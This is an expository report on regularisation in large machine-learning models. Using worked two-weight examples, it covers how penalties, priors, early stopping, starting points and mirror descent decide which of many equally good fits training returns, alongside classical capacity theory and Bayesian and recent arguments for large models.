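# Large models with regularisation: choosing which solution a learner finds

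## Why the training data leave many solutions open

Regularisation in machine learning means steering a learning procedure towards some solutions and away from others that fit the data about as well. It matters most for large models, because a model with more adjustable numbers than its data can determine has many settings that fit equally well. Which of them training produces depends on something other than the data. Many researchers now take advantage of this by using a large, flexible model and adding a regulariser that favours the sort of solution they want. The more traditional advice is to keep the model small or rigid so that it contains fewer bad solutions.

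### Models, losses and errors

Most of the theory concerns supervised learning, which starts from examples that each pair an input with the output a good predictor should give. An input might be a photograph, and its output the name of the animal in it. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Setting their values gives a function that turns any input into a prediction. For example, a simple model for an input of two numbers, x1 and x2, predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, where w1 and w2 are the parameters. A neural network is a much longer formula, built in layers, with up to many billions of parameters. The model class is the set of functions that a model can represent with different parameter values.

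A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the correct output, usually as the squared difference when outputs are numerical. Training lowers the average loss over the training examples, most often by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The average loss on these examples is the training error, and the average loss on new examples is the test error. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur divide the task into making the training error small and making the gap between training and test error small. A model underfits when its training error stays high, and overfits when the gap grows too large, typically because it has memorised quirks of its training examples.

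Two people can fit the same model class to the same data and get different functions, because the result also depends on the estimator, the whole rule that turns data into one fitted model. It consists of the loss, any penalties added to it, the optimiser, the starting point and the decision when to stop.

### One observation and two weights

Suppose the two-weight model has a single training example, the input x = (1, 2) with the output y = 5. A perfect fit requires

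w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

This is one equation in two unknowns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses the same example with 1 in place of 5. The solutions form a straight line in the plane of possible weights, and every point on it has zero training error. This line is the solution set, which contains all parameter settings that fit the training data to a given standard, in this case perfectly. Three points on the line show the difficulty.

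| Weights (w1, w2) | Prediction at (1, 2), the training input | Prediction at (2, 4) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The three solutions agree at the training input and at (2, 4), which is twice the training input. At (1, 0) they predict 1, 0 and 5. The observation gives no reason to choose one over another, and further training would not help, because the loss and its gradient are already zero at all three.

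The disagreement has no limit. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + t·(2, −1) for some number t, and the values 0, −0.5 and 2 give the three rows of the table. At a new input (a, b) the prediction is therefore

a + 2b + t·(2a − b).

If b is twice a, the last term is zero and all solutions give the same prediction. For any other input, the prediction can be any number, depending on t. For example, one solution fits the training data perfectly and predicts a million at (1, 0).

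Zhao states the general case in matrix form, with the training inputs stacked into a matrix A and the outputs into a vector b. The solutions are all weight vectors w with A·w = b. If A·z = 0 for some direction z, adding any multiple of z to one solution gives another, because it changes no prediction on the training data. With n examples and m > n weights, there are at least m − n independent directions of this kind.

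More data shrink the set. A second example at (1, 0) with output 1 would leave only the weights (1, 2). Add a third example with some measurement noise in it, and usually no setting fits all three exactly; the loss then has a single lowest point and settles the matter alone. The tutorial *Double Descent Demystified* (2023) draws the boundary by counting: a model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than training examples and underparameterised if it has fewer, and the interpolation threshold lies where the numbers are equal. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, noise included. (Test error often peaks near the threshold and falls again beyond it, a pattern called double descent.)

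Training examples can fit several rules that disagree about new cases. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, imagine a learner that has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that is stable and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not" fits both cases, and so does "cubes are stable and spheres are not", but the two rules give opposite answers for a small blue sphere. To choose between them, the learner needs a bias, which Mitchell (1980) defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. No single bias is best for every problem. Gordon and desJardins cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learners perform equally well when their performance is averaged uniformly over every possible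 problem.

### Many settings, fewer functions

In the example so far, each point on the line has stood for a different function, but in general different settings can give the same function. For instance, we can write the two weights as squares, w1 = u1² and w2 = u2², a change of variables that Zhao also studies. The weights (1, 2) then correspond to four settings of u, since each entry can be positive or negative, and all four make identical predictions. Neural networks have the same redundancy on a large scale. Swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function, so a layer of ten units has over 3.6 million orderings that compute the same function.

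Sometimes all the parameter settings that fit the training data compute the same function. For example, a model that predicts (a + b)·x from a single number x has two parameters, and infinitely many pairs fit the observation x = 1, y = 5, but they all give the function 5x. The model is overparameterised in the sense that it has more parameters than observations, yet that one observation determines its predictions on every new input. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues more generally that parameter counts are a poor proxy for complexity and that what matters is how the parameters control the properties of the functions. In this report, "overparameterised" therefore means having enough free parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well. The choice among those settings matters only if the resulting functions disagree on inputs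 that someone cares about.

### Large networks and large corpora

Image classifiers show that the disagreement occurs in practice. In a 2016 experiment that Wilson discusses, Zhang and colleagues found that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, could fit training images with random labels perfectly, while the same kind of network generalised well from correct labels. It follows that some perfect fits to correct labels generalise badly. If a network is large enough to fit any labelling of 20,000 images, some setting of its parameters fits right labels for the first half and wrong labels for the second. That setting fits the first half perfectly but gets every image in the second half wrong. Ordinary training on the first half does not usually find such a setting, though the training error would be the same if it did.

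A low test error does not fully determine the solution either. *Position* (2024), a paper on the theory of language models, describes a "saturation regime" in which training reaches the lowest possible test loss and several different solutions share it. We cannot tell from their equal test losses how these solutions differ on unfamiliar inputs. In the running example, if every test input were a multiple of (1, 2), each point on the line would fit the test data perfectly, and the prediction at (1, 0) would still be undetermined.

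Large language models are a less clear case than image classifiers. Developers typically train them on only one or a few passes through enormous collections of text, so the data may well outnumber the parameters. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected published figures for 257 base models. Among conventional ("dense") models, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Wilson accordingly says that language models are often not overparameterised, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes underparameterisation as the assumption behind the belief that scaling up is enough.

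Measurements of how much models can store support the same conclusion. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure carries over to a larger model the paper mentions, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that model has room for roughly one five-hundredth of a bit per token, which is too little to interpolate its corpus.

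The position reverses when text is scarce and developers train on it repeatedly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. The largest had seven parameters per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is about 25 bits of capacity per token, more than it takes to specify any token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Under the standard training recipe, these models overfitted. Too many passes over the data raised the loss on held-out text, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned.

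Between these extremes, the number of distinct tokens per parameter is only a rough guide. Huang and colleagues saw no overfitting through four passes with 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports runs with 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, on models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Test loss was lowest at around four passes on general web text and around three on computer code, where twelve passes were clearly worse than one. Repetition can thus do harm while tokens still outnumber parameters, because tokens are not independent equations. Much of any text is predictable from the rest, and what a model can memorise depends on how much information is not predictable.

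### Acting on the fit or on the model

Practitioners have many remedies for overfitting. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, says that some seem to restrict the model while others seem to make it more expressive. The remedies can be sorted by whether they change what the model can represent or only which fit the training procedure returns.

Estimator-level regularisation is any measure that changes which member of a fixed model class training selects. Model-level regularisation is any measure that changes which functions the model can represent. In the running example, a penalty on large weights leaves every point on the line available but changes which one training selects, whereas requiring the two weights to be equal rules out all but one point. For real networks, stopping training early is an estimator-level measure, and removing layers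 is a model-level one.

The same aim can often be pursued through either the model or the estimator. A convolutional network is a fully connected network with most of its connections deleted and the remaining ones forced to share weights across positions in the image. This restriction is model-level because it removes many functions from the class. Wilson sketches an estimator-level counterpart that keeps all the connections but penalises both the weights that a convolutional network would lack and the differences between weights that it would share. Every function is then still available, but those that depart from the convolutional structure are penalised.

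Some changes both restrict the model and influence which of the remaining solutions training finds. Writing the weights as squares, for example, rules out negative weights and changes the path gradient descent takes through the weights that are left. Wilson likewise notes that a network's architecture can favour some of the functions it can represent over others. In such cases it is better to apply the test to each effect separately than to the technique as a whole.

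"Estimator-level" and "model-level" are not standard terms, and the literature has several near-equivalents. Gordon and desJardins write of "procedural" and "representational" bias, while the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses "preference" and "restriction" bias. Wilson contrasts "soft" inductive biases with restriction biases. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, also uses the soft and hard wording. It claims that in large neural networks, the hard limits on what the model can represent shape learning less than the soft constraints within those limits.

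## The argument for a large model with a regulariser

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A large model can represent the preferred solution, meaning the one the designer wants, and its extra size does no harm once someone has tuned the regularisation.
2. The training data leave many solutions open.
3. The regulariser determines which of them training returns.
4. The solution that the regulariser ranks first is the preferred one.

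On this argument, a designer should use a large model with a regulariser rather than a model small enough to exclude the bad solutions.

The two-weight model with one observation, w1 + 2·w2 = 5, illustrates each premise. A line of weights fits the observation (premise 2). A very slight penalty on the squared weights selects (1, 2), the point on the line nearest to zero (premise 3). The observation alone doesn't determine whether (1, 2) is right. If the second input is irrelevant, the right weights are (5, 0) and the penalty has selected the wrong point (premise 4). If the output depends on the product of the two inputs, no setting of the two weights can represent it, and a larger model is needed (premise 1).

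The argument applies when designers don't know the form of the right answer, as is usual in machine learning. If they did, they could build it into a small model instead. Few people dispute that a larger model can represent more, but the claim that the extra size does no harm is much more contentious because it goes against several decades of theory.

### The classical case for a small model class

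Statistical learning theory studies when a low training error is good evidence of a low error on new data. If a single function is chosen in advance, its average error on a random sample will be close to its average error on new cases from the same source. But a learner sees the sample first and picks a function because its training error is low, and with enough functions to pick from, some will fit well by luck.

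The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which requires that, with high probability, the training error of every function in the class lies within some margin ε of its true error. The learner's choice is then safe whichever function it picks. For a class of K functions and m examples, the probability that at least one classifier's training error is off by more than ε is at most

2K·exp(−2mε²).

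Keeping this below 5% with a margin of 0.05 takes about 2,120 examples for a thousand functions and about 3,500 for a million.

Most model classes are infinite, so the theory replaces K with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. The best-known measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central theorem, which states that a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. Capacity need not match the number of parameters,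 since the curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

For neural networks of simple threshold units, though, capacity does follow the number of weights closely. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, considered a network with W weights and N units that classifies all but a fraction ε/2 of its training examples correctly. They proved that it will almost certainly classify all but a fraction ε of new examples correctly if the number of training examples is at least

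(32W/ε)·ln(32N/ε).

With 1,000 weights, 50 units and a target of 90% accuracy, this comes to about 3.1 million examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant far too large. Dropping the constant and the logarithm leaves W/ε, which is ten examples per weight at this accuracy and matched a rule of thumb already in use. They also proved a partial converse for networks with one hidden layer. With fewer than roughly W/ε examples, any learning algorithm has some fixed chance of missing the accuracy target on some data sources, even though the network could classify those sources perfectly.

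This case for small classes has two strengths. First, it doesn't assume that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds whatever process generates the data, as long as new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Second, if the class is too small to contain a good function, the designer finds out because the training error stays high. The designer gets no such warning from a large model that fits the training examples perfectly.

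Even the best function in a small class may be poor. The error of the chosen function is the sum of the approximation error, which is the error of the best function in the class, and the estimation error, which is how much worse the chosen function is than the best one. A larger class tends to reduce the approximation error and increase the estimation error. This is called the bias-complexity trade-off. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, split the error of a neural network in the same way. A lecture from Carnegie Mellon University, *Model Regularization and Model Complexity* (2021), illustrates the trade-off with an approximation error proportional to 1/c and an estimation error proportional to c/√n, where c is the size that the constraint allows and n is the number of examples. If both constants are 1, the best c is the fourth root of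 n, so even on the classical account the best size grows with the data. For 10,000 examples, the best c is 10 and the total error is 0.2. For 160,000 examples, the best c is 20 and the total error is 0.1.

### Structural risk minimisation

Classical theory also has its own way of using a very large class. Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik introduced, arranges a large class as a sequence of smaller ones of increasing capacity, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has its own uniform convergence margin, which is wider for the richer classes. The rule then returns the function that minimises

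training error + margin of the smallest class containing that function.

Suppose the best polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 10 have training errors of 0.20, 0.08 and 0, and their classes have margins of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The sums are 0.25, 0.18 and 0.30, so the rule selects the cubic, which has the smallest sum, even though the tenth-degree polynomial fits the training data perfectly. This is estimator-level regularisation because every polynomial in the sequence remains available. The margins have to be slightly wider because the guarantee must hold for all the classes at once.

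Baum and Haussler had a similar idea for networks. They observed that people often choose a large architecture because they don't know how complex the rule is, and then use a training method that sets as many weights as possible to zero. The number of examples such a network needs depends mainly on how many weights are not zero. If the 1,000 weights in the calculation above remain from a network with a million connections, a thousand times as many, the requirement rises only from 3.1 million examples to about 7.5 million.

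The guarantees have two serious limits. They are worst-case results, so they can require far more data than a typical problem needs. *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks* (Turmon and Fine, 1994) put the existing estimates orders of magnitude above what practice indicated. The guarantees also can't cover a model that interpolates noisy data. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if 10% of labels are unpredictable even for the best possible classifier, a model with zero training error has a true error of at least 10%. The gap between training error and true error then never falls below 0.1, however much data there is. Such a model may still predict well, but uniform convergence can't explain why.

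### From the number of weights to their size

In the 1990s several researchers stopped treating the number of weights as the quantity to control. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed limiting the information in the weights, and listed cutting connections as one of many ways to do so.

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, gave the idea a theorem. The VC dimension counts every labelling that a class can produce, including those where the outputs barely fall on the right side of the threshold. Bartlett used a stricter count, the fat-shattering dimension, which includes only labellings that the network produces with a clearance of at least γ. Consider networks with one hidden layer and n inputs, each no larger than B, and suppose that the magnitudes of the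 weights into any unit add up to at most A. Apart from logarithmic factors, the fat-shattering dimension is then at most proportional to

B²·A⁶·log(n)/γ⁴.

With A fixed, the bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, but doubling A multiplies the bound by 64. In exchange, the bound counts a correctly classified training example as an error if its clearance is below γ.

This proves the "no harm" half of premise 1, provided the larger network fits the data without larger total weights per unit, which a designer can encourage with a penalty. In the conference version, *For valid generalization …*, Bartlett notes that minimising the bound over all values of A amounts to minimising training error plus a penalty on weight size. This is structural risk minimisation again, with the classes ordered by the size of the weights rather than their number, and Bartlett took it as support for weight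 decay and early stopping. The result is much weaker for deep networks, because the exponent on A becomes ℓ(ℓ + 1) with ℓ layers. For ten layers the exponent is 110, so the bound is of little use unless the weights are very small.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), a later analysis of how networks learn over time, similarly concludes that making a model larger does not harm generalisation, provided that training starts from small weights. The analysis mostly covers networks with at most one hidden layer.

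### Bayesian models with many parameters

Bayesian statisticians arrived at large models by another route. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that describes which values are plausible before any data are seen, and then update it with the data. In *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, MacKay explains that a penalty on squared weights corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and that the strength of the penalty can be estimated from the data. MacKay also calculates how many parameters are well determined by the data, with the rest determined by the prior.

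MacKay's entry won a 1993 competition to predict a building's energy use from weather data. Many of the candidate inputs might have been irrelevant, so MacKay gave each its own penalty instead of deciding which to drop. Setting the strengths of these penalties from the data shrank the weights on useless inputs towards zero. Replacing them with a standard regulariser raised the error on validation data by between 5% and 30%. On the competition's test data the effect was smaller and less consistent. The individual penalties reduced the error from 71.2 to 64.7 for electricity and from 0.668 to 0.642 for cooling water, but increased it from 0.495 to 0.532 for heating. The result supports keeping doubtful inputs and penalising them, but it is not evidence about large networks, because MacKay's had only four to eight hidden units.

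Radford Neal studied priors for networks as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. A network's output is a sum over its hidden units, so if each unit's contribution has the same variance, adding units makes the functions drawn from the prior ever more extreme. Neal therefore reduced the prior variance of each unit's contribution as the network grows. With H units that each contribute a variance of 1/H, the total variance is 1 for any H, and the prior over functions converges to a limit as H increases. *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996) reports good results on small data sets from large networks with priors of this kind, and concludes that the amount of data need not limit the size of the network. Neal also wrote that deliberately limiting a model's complexity "is not fruitful" if the problem is clearly a complex one. If a simple model beats a complex one, Neal recommends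 finding out what made it succeed and building that into a different complex model.

The Bayesian results do not transfer directly to ordinary training, because Neal's method averages the predictions of many networks, weighted by their probability, while ordinary training returns a single network. Neal explained in the comments on a blog post by Gelman that an average over complex functions can be much simpler than any typical one of them. A single network from the same large model is not simplified by averaging in this way.

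In that post, *Against parsimony, again* (2005), Gelman accepts that keeping models simple guards against overfitting when the fitting method is least squares or something similar. But Gelman prefers hierarchical models, in which the parameters share a distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. Given 100 possible predictors, Gelman would rather keep them all and shrink their coefficients than select the best five, but concedes that selection might work better in practice until the methods for shrinking are fully developed. Gelman also concedes that Bayesian models with very many parameters can overfit, and ranks this among the five most important open problems in statistics.

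Peter Grünwald, who works on the statistical theory of data compression, raised a harder problem in the same comments. With some very flexible models and priors, Bayesian predictions never converge to the truth, even though the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it. So a large model must contain the right answer, and its prior must also rank that answer well, which is premise 4.

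In a later exchange, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay agrees with Gelman and Neal that people should use "models the size of a house", and adds that Bayesian inference penalises needless complexity anyway. His example is a curve with infinitely many parameters and one setting that controls how wiggly it can be. The wiggliest setting would allow the closest fit, but the data are more probable under a smoother one, because a prior that allows every kind of wiggle gives little probability to any particular data set. Gelman replies that bigger models need bigger priors, and admits he has only recently thought seriously about how to construct them. One commenter gives a reason to prefer small models that is unrelated to overfitting. An ecologist may prefer 90% accuracy from two variables to 95% from ten, because someone has to go out and measure them.

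By 2016 the preference for large models was textbook advice. In *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write that the best model in practice is almost always a large one with suitable regularisation. They also say that designers seldom use the classical bounds, because the bounds are too loose and depend on a model's capacity, which is hard to determine for deep networks.

### Wilson's polynomial

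The most general recent statement comes from Wilson, who argues that restricting the model class is unnecessary and often undesirable. The designer should allow any solution that might describe the data and express preferences softly. Wilson's main illustration is a polynomial

f(x) = w0 + w1·x + w2·x² + … + wJ·x^J

with a large maximum order J. The training loss is the error on the data plus the penalty

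w0² + γ·w1² + γ²·w2² + … + γ^J·wJ², with γ greater than 1.

Each additional power of x is penalised γ times as heavily as the one before, so the fit relies on low-order terms unless higher ones are needed to match the data. Wilson says that if the data lie on a straight line, the model will be biased towards that line.

The solution a learner finds depends strongly on γ. For example, a 15th-order polynomial fits the observations y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1 exactly when w0 is zero and the other fifteen coefficients add up to 1. Among these exact fits, the one with the lowest penalty has each of the other coefficients wj proportional to 1/γ^j.

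| Solution | Coefficient of x | Prediction at x = 0.5 | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Lowest penalty, γ = 1 (all terms cost the same) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 4,369 |
| Lowest penalty, γ = 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 15 |
| Lowest penalty, γ = 10 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.25 |

All four solutions in the table fit both observations exactly. None of the penalties returns the straight line, because spreading the coefficient over several terms always reduces a squared penalty slightly, but with γ = 10 the result is close. Extra size is harmless at that value, where raising the maximum order from 15 to 150 leaves the prediction at x = 2 at 2.25, but not with γ = 2, where the prediction rises from 15 to 150. With sixteen distinct observations on the line, an exact fit would determine all sixteen coefficients of the 15th-order polynomial, so γ would no longer matter.

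The row for γ = 1 is relevant to an old disagreement about whether Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of intermediate order. Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook found that it did. Wilson attributes this to the prior, which treated all coefficients alike. With a prior that is tighter for higher-order coefficients, the same method could favour an arbitrarily high order, as Rasmussen and Ghahramani had shown in 2000 for a similar model built from waves.

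Wilson tested the idea on three regression problems of varying complexity, using a 2nd-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with the growing penalty. Averaged over 100 fits, the regularised polynomial was as good as or better than both alternatives on every problem and at every size of training set. It matched the 2nd-order polynomial when data were scarce and the ordinary 15th-order one when data were plentiful. The experiment cleanly shows that one large model can replace a choice between sizes. But the problems have a single input, and preferring low-order terms is sensible for many smooth curves. The same penalty would be a disadvantage on small samples if high-order terms dominated the function.

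Wilson regards structural risk minimisation as a narrower version of the same approach. Its users typically trade some fit for a simpler model class, and don't take it to justify models of any size. Wilson's soft preferences can also apply among solutions that fit the data perfectly, including its noise, and they need not come from an explicit penalty. Wilson argues that adding parameters to a neural network often strengthens its preference for simple solutions, in which case the model's size is part of the regulariser.

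Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this changes what "simple" refers to. In classical theory it describes a class of functions, and a theorem connects the capacity of the class to performance on new data. The same guarantee holds for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions. In the newer accounts, "simple" describes an individual function, and they know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation. This simplicity also depends on how the function is written. A penalty on powers of x favours straight lines over sine waves, whereas a penalty on the frequencies of a sum of waves does the opposite. Wilson answers that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds supply the connection, since they give stronger guarantees for functions that fit well and had a high prior weight. Those bounds hold for any prior chosen before seeing the data, but they are informative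 only if the prior happens to favour functions that fit.

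## Regularising the estimator: penalties, priors, stopping rules and optimisers

Premise 3 is that the regulariser determines which solution training returns. We can check this by hand for most common regularisers, using the two-weight model with the observation w1 + 2·w2 = 5. They return different points, and some of them add no penalty to the loss.

### Squared and absolute-value penalties

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights to the squared error. In the running example it minimises

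(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² + λ·(w1² + w2²),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum lies at 5/(5 + λ) times the vector (1, 2). With λ = 5 the weights are (0.5, 1), which underfit, because they predict 2.5 at the training input instead of 5. As λ falls towards zero, the weights approach (1, 2), the point on the line nearest to zero.

The lasso penalises absolute values instead, with λ·(|w1| + |w2|) as the second term. For λ below 20 its minimum is at (0, 2.5 − λ/8), which tends to (0, 2.5) as the penalty vanishes. The first weight is exactly zero at every penalty strength because raising w2 by 1 adds 2 to the prediction, while raising w1 by 1 adds only 1 for the same increase in penalty. A squared penalty barely increases as a weight moves away from zero, so ridge regression uses both weights. Statisticians use the lasso to select inputs because it produces exact zeros. Like ridge regression,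 however, it does not find (5, 0), the right answer if the second input is irrelevant.

Practitioners usually apply the squared penalty to neural networks as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. This is the same as adding the penalty to the loss for plain gradient descent, but not for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately.

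### Penalties as priors

MacKay's correspondence between squared penalties and bell-shaped priors takes two lines to derive. Suppose the output equals w1·x1 + w2·x2 plus bell-shaped noise of variance s², and the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ². After the observation, the logarithm of the probability of the weights is, up to a constant,

−(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)²/(2s²) − (w1² + w2²)/(2τ²).

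Multiplying by −2s² gives the ridge objective with λ = s²/τ², the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. The ridge solution is therefore the most probable setting of the weights. The lasso corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−|w|/b), which has a sharp peak at zero, and its λ is 2s²/b.

The correspondence also explains the underfitting. If s² = 5 and τ² = 1, the noiseless output at (1, 2) has mean zero and variance 1 + 4 = 5 under the prior. The noise variance is also 5, so the best estimate of the noise is half the observed output of 5. The weights (0.5, 1) are a mistake only if the real noise is smaller than the designer assumed.

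A penalty recovers only the peak of the Bayesian posterior distribution. With τ² = 1 and no noise, the posterior predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0), with a standard deviation of about 0.9, whereas ridge regression returns only the 1. For the lasso, the peak is also unrepresentative of the posterior, because its first weight is exactly zero, a value that has zero probability under the posterior.

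### Gradient descent from different starting points

Gradient descent without any penalty also singles out one solution. On half the squared error, with step size η, its update is

new w = w + η·(5 − w1 − 2·w2)·(1, 2).

Every update is a multiple of the training input (1, 2). If the weights start at zero, they therefore always equal c(1, 2) for some number c, and their prediction at the training input is 5c. The only exact fit they can reach is c = 1. With η = 0.1, the error halves at each step, and the weights pass through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) as they approach (1, 2).

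This is also the minimum-norm solution. Any other exact fit has the form (1, 2) + t·(2, −1), and since the two vectors are perpendicular, its squared length is 5 + 5t². The same proof works for many examples. Each update is a combination of training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a combination. Any two exact fits differ by a vector z with A·z = 0, so z is perpendicular to every training input. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding a nonzero z to a combination of training inputs makes it longer.

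Starting from (4, 0), the initial prediction is 4 and the error is 1, so gradient descent adds 0.2·(1, 2) in total and stops at (4.2, 0.4). This is the exact fit nearest to (4, 0), and it predicts 4.2 at the new input (1, 0), where the solution reached from zero predicts 1. Gradient descent never changes the part of the starting point that is perpendicular to the training inputs. The starting point is therefore part of the regulariser, just as a penalty is, and in a linear model, starting from an earlier model's weights amounts to a preference for staying close to them. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) traces the result that gradient descent finds the fit closest to its start to a 1996 work by Engl and colleagues, and possibly earlier.

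The loss also affects which solution the learner finds. In classification, the logistic loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. From any starting point, this direction tends to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two classes with the widest gap. Convergence is very slow, however, so the starting point may still affect the solution when training ends.

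With the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the right side by a margin of at least 1, even the step size can change which solution training finds. Sun and colleagues give a case with three weights that start at (−1, −2, −3), where each example requires one weight to be at least 1. Training reaches zero loss at (1, 2, 1) with steps of size 2 and at (2, 1, 3) with steps of size 3.

### Early stopping

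The first step of gradient descent in the running example reached (0.5, 1), which is also the ridge solution with λ = 5. Stopping after t steps gives the same solution as ridge with λ = 5/(2^t − 1), which is 5 after one step, 1.67 after two and 0.71 after three, so training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

With more data the match is less simple, because gradient descent learns some directions faster than others. Ali and colleagues derived the general formula for linear models in 2019. Take a direction along which the inputs have mean square s. Stopping after t steps from zero then acts like a squared penalty of strength

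s/((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1)

on that direction. Suppose η = 0.1 and the data have one direction with s = 5 and another with s = 1. After five steps the implied penalties are 0.16 and 1.44, and training has completed 97% of the fit in the first direction but only 41% in the second. Early stopping therefore resembles ridge regression with an extra penalty on directions in which the inputs vary little. This helps when those directions mostly contain noise, and it does harm when they contain the signal.

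### Choosing the preference with mirror descent

Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, lets a designer choose which exact fit the optimiser prefers. The designer picks a potential ψ, a bowl-shaped function of the weights, and each step changes the gradient of ψ instead of the weights themselves:

∇ψ(new w) = ∇ψ(w) − η·∇L(w),

where L is the loss. The new weights are those whose gradient has the required value. If ψ is half the squared length of w, then ∇ψ(w) is w itself and the rule is ordinary gradient descent.

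The earlier proof needs only a small change. In the running example, ∇ψ(w), rather than w, now moves by multiples of (1, 2). For the potential (|w1|^q + |w2|^q)/q, starting at zero keeps |w1|^(q−1) and |w2|^(q−1) in the ratio 1 to 2, and the exact fit then determines w.

| Potential | Weights reached from zero | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1.1 | (0.002, 2.499) | 0.002 |
| q = 2 (gradient descent) | (1, 2) | 1 |
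| q = 3 | (1.31, 1.85) | 1.31 |
| q = 10 | (1.58, 1.71) | 1.58 |

Each row is the exact fit with the lowest potential. A value of q just above 1 nearly reproduces the lasso, while a large q favours weights of equal size. From any other start v, mirror descent reaches the exact fit w with the smallest Bregman divergence,

D(w, v) = ψ(w) − ψ(v) − ∇ψ(v)·(w − v),

which is the height of ψ at w above its tangent plane at v. For gradient descent this is half the squared distance. The result holds for any linear model if the steps are small enough. Sun and colleagues extended it to classification with the logistic loss, where potentials of this kind each lead to their own version of the maximum margin.

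The result is only approximate for neural networks, because they are not linear. Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, proved that training that starts close enough to the solution set ends very near the closest solution. They also gave a plausibility argument, but not a proof, that random starts are close in very large networks, since the squared distance to the solution set should shrink roughly in proportion to the number of examples divided by the number of weights. If so, making a network larger makes it more predictable which solution the optimiser reaches.

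Their experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million weights. They trained the network from each of eight random starts near zero, once with each of four potentials, until it classified every training image correctly. The table gives the divergences between one start and the four solutions reached from it.

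| Potential used to measure divergence | Solution for q just above 1 | Solution for q = 2 | Solution for q = 3 | Solution for q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q just above 1 | 141 | 9,190 | 41,000 | 234,000 |
| q = 2 | 3,150 | 562 | 1,240 | 6,890 |
| q = 3 | 43,100 | 107 | 53.5 | 185 |
| q = 10 | 7 × 10¹³ | 972 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

In every row, the smallest number is for the solution that training with the same potential found. The starting point had an equally clear effect. With q = 2, each solution was about 560 to 610 from its own starting point and about 2,800 to 2,900 from the other seven. These results agree with the theory, but they compare only the 32 solutions that training reached, out of infinitely many, so they don't show that any of the 32 is the closest of all possible solutions.

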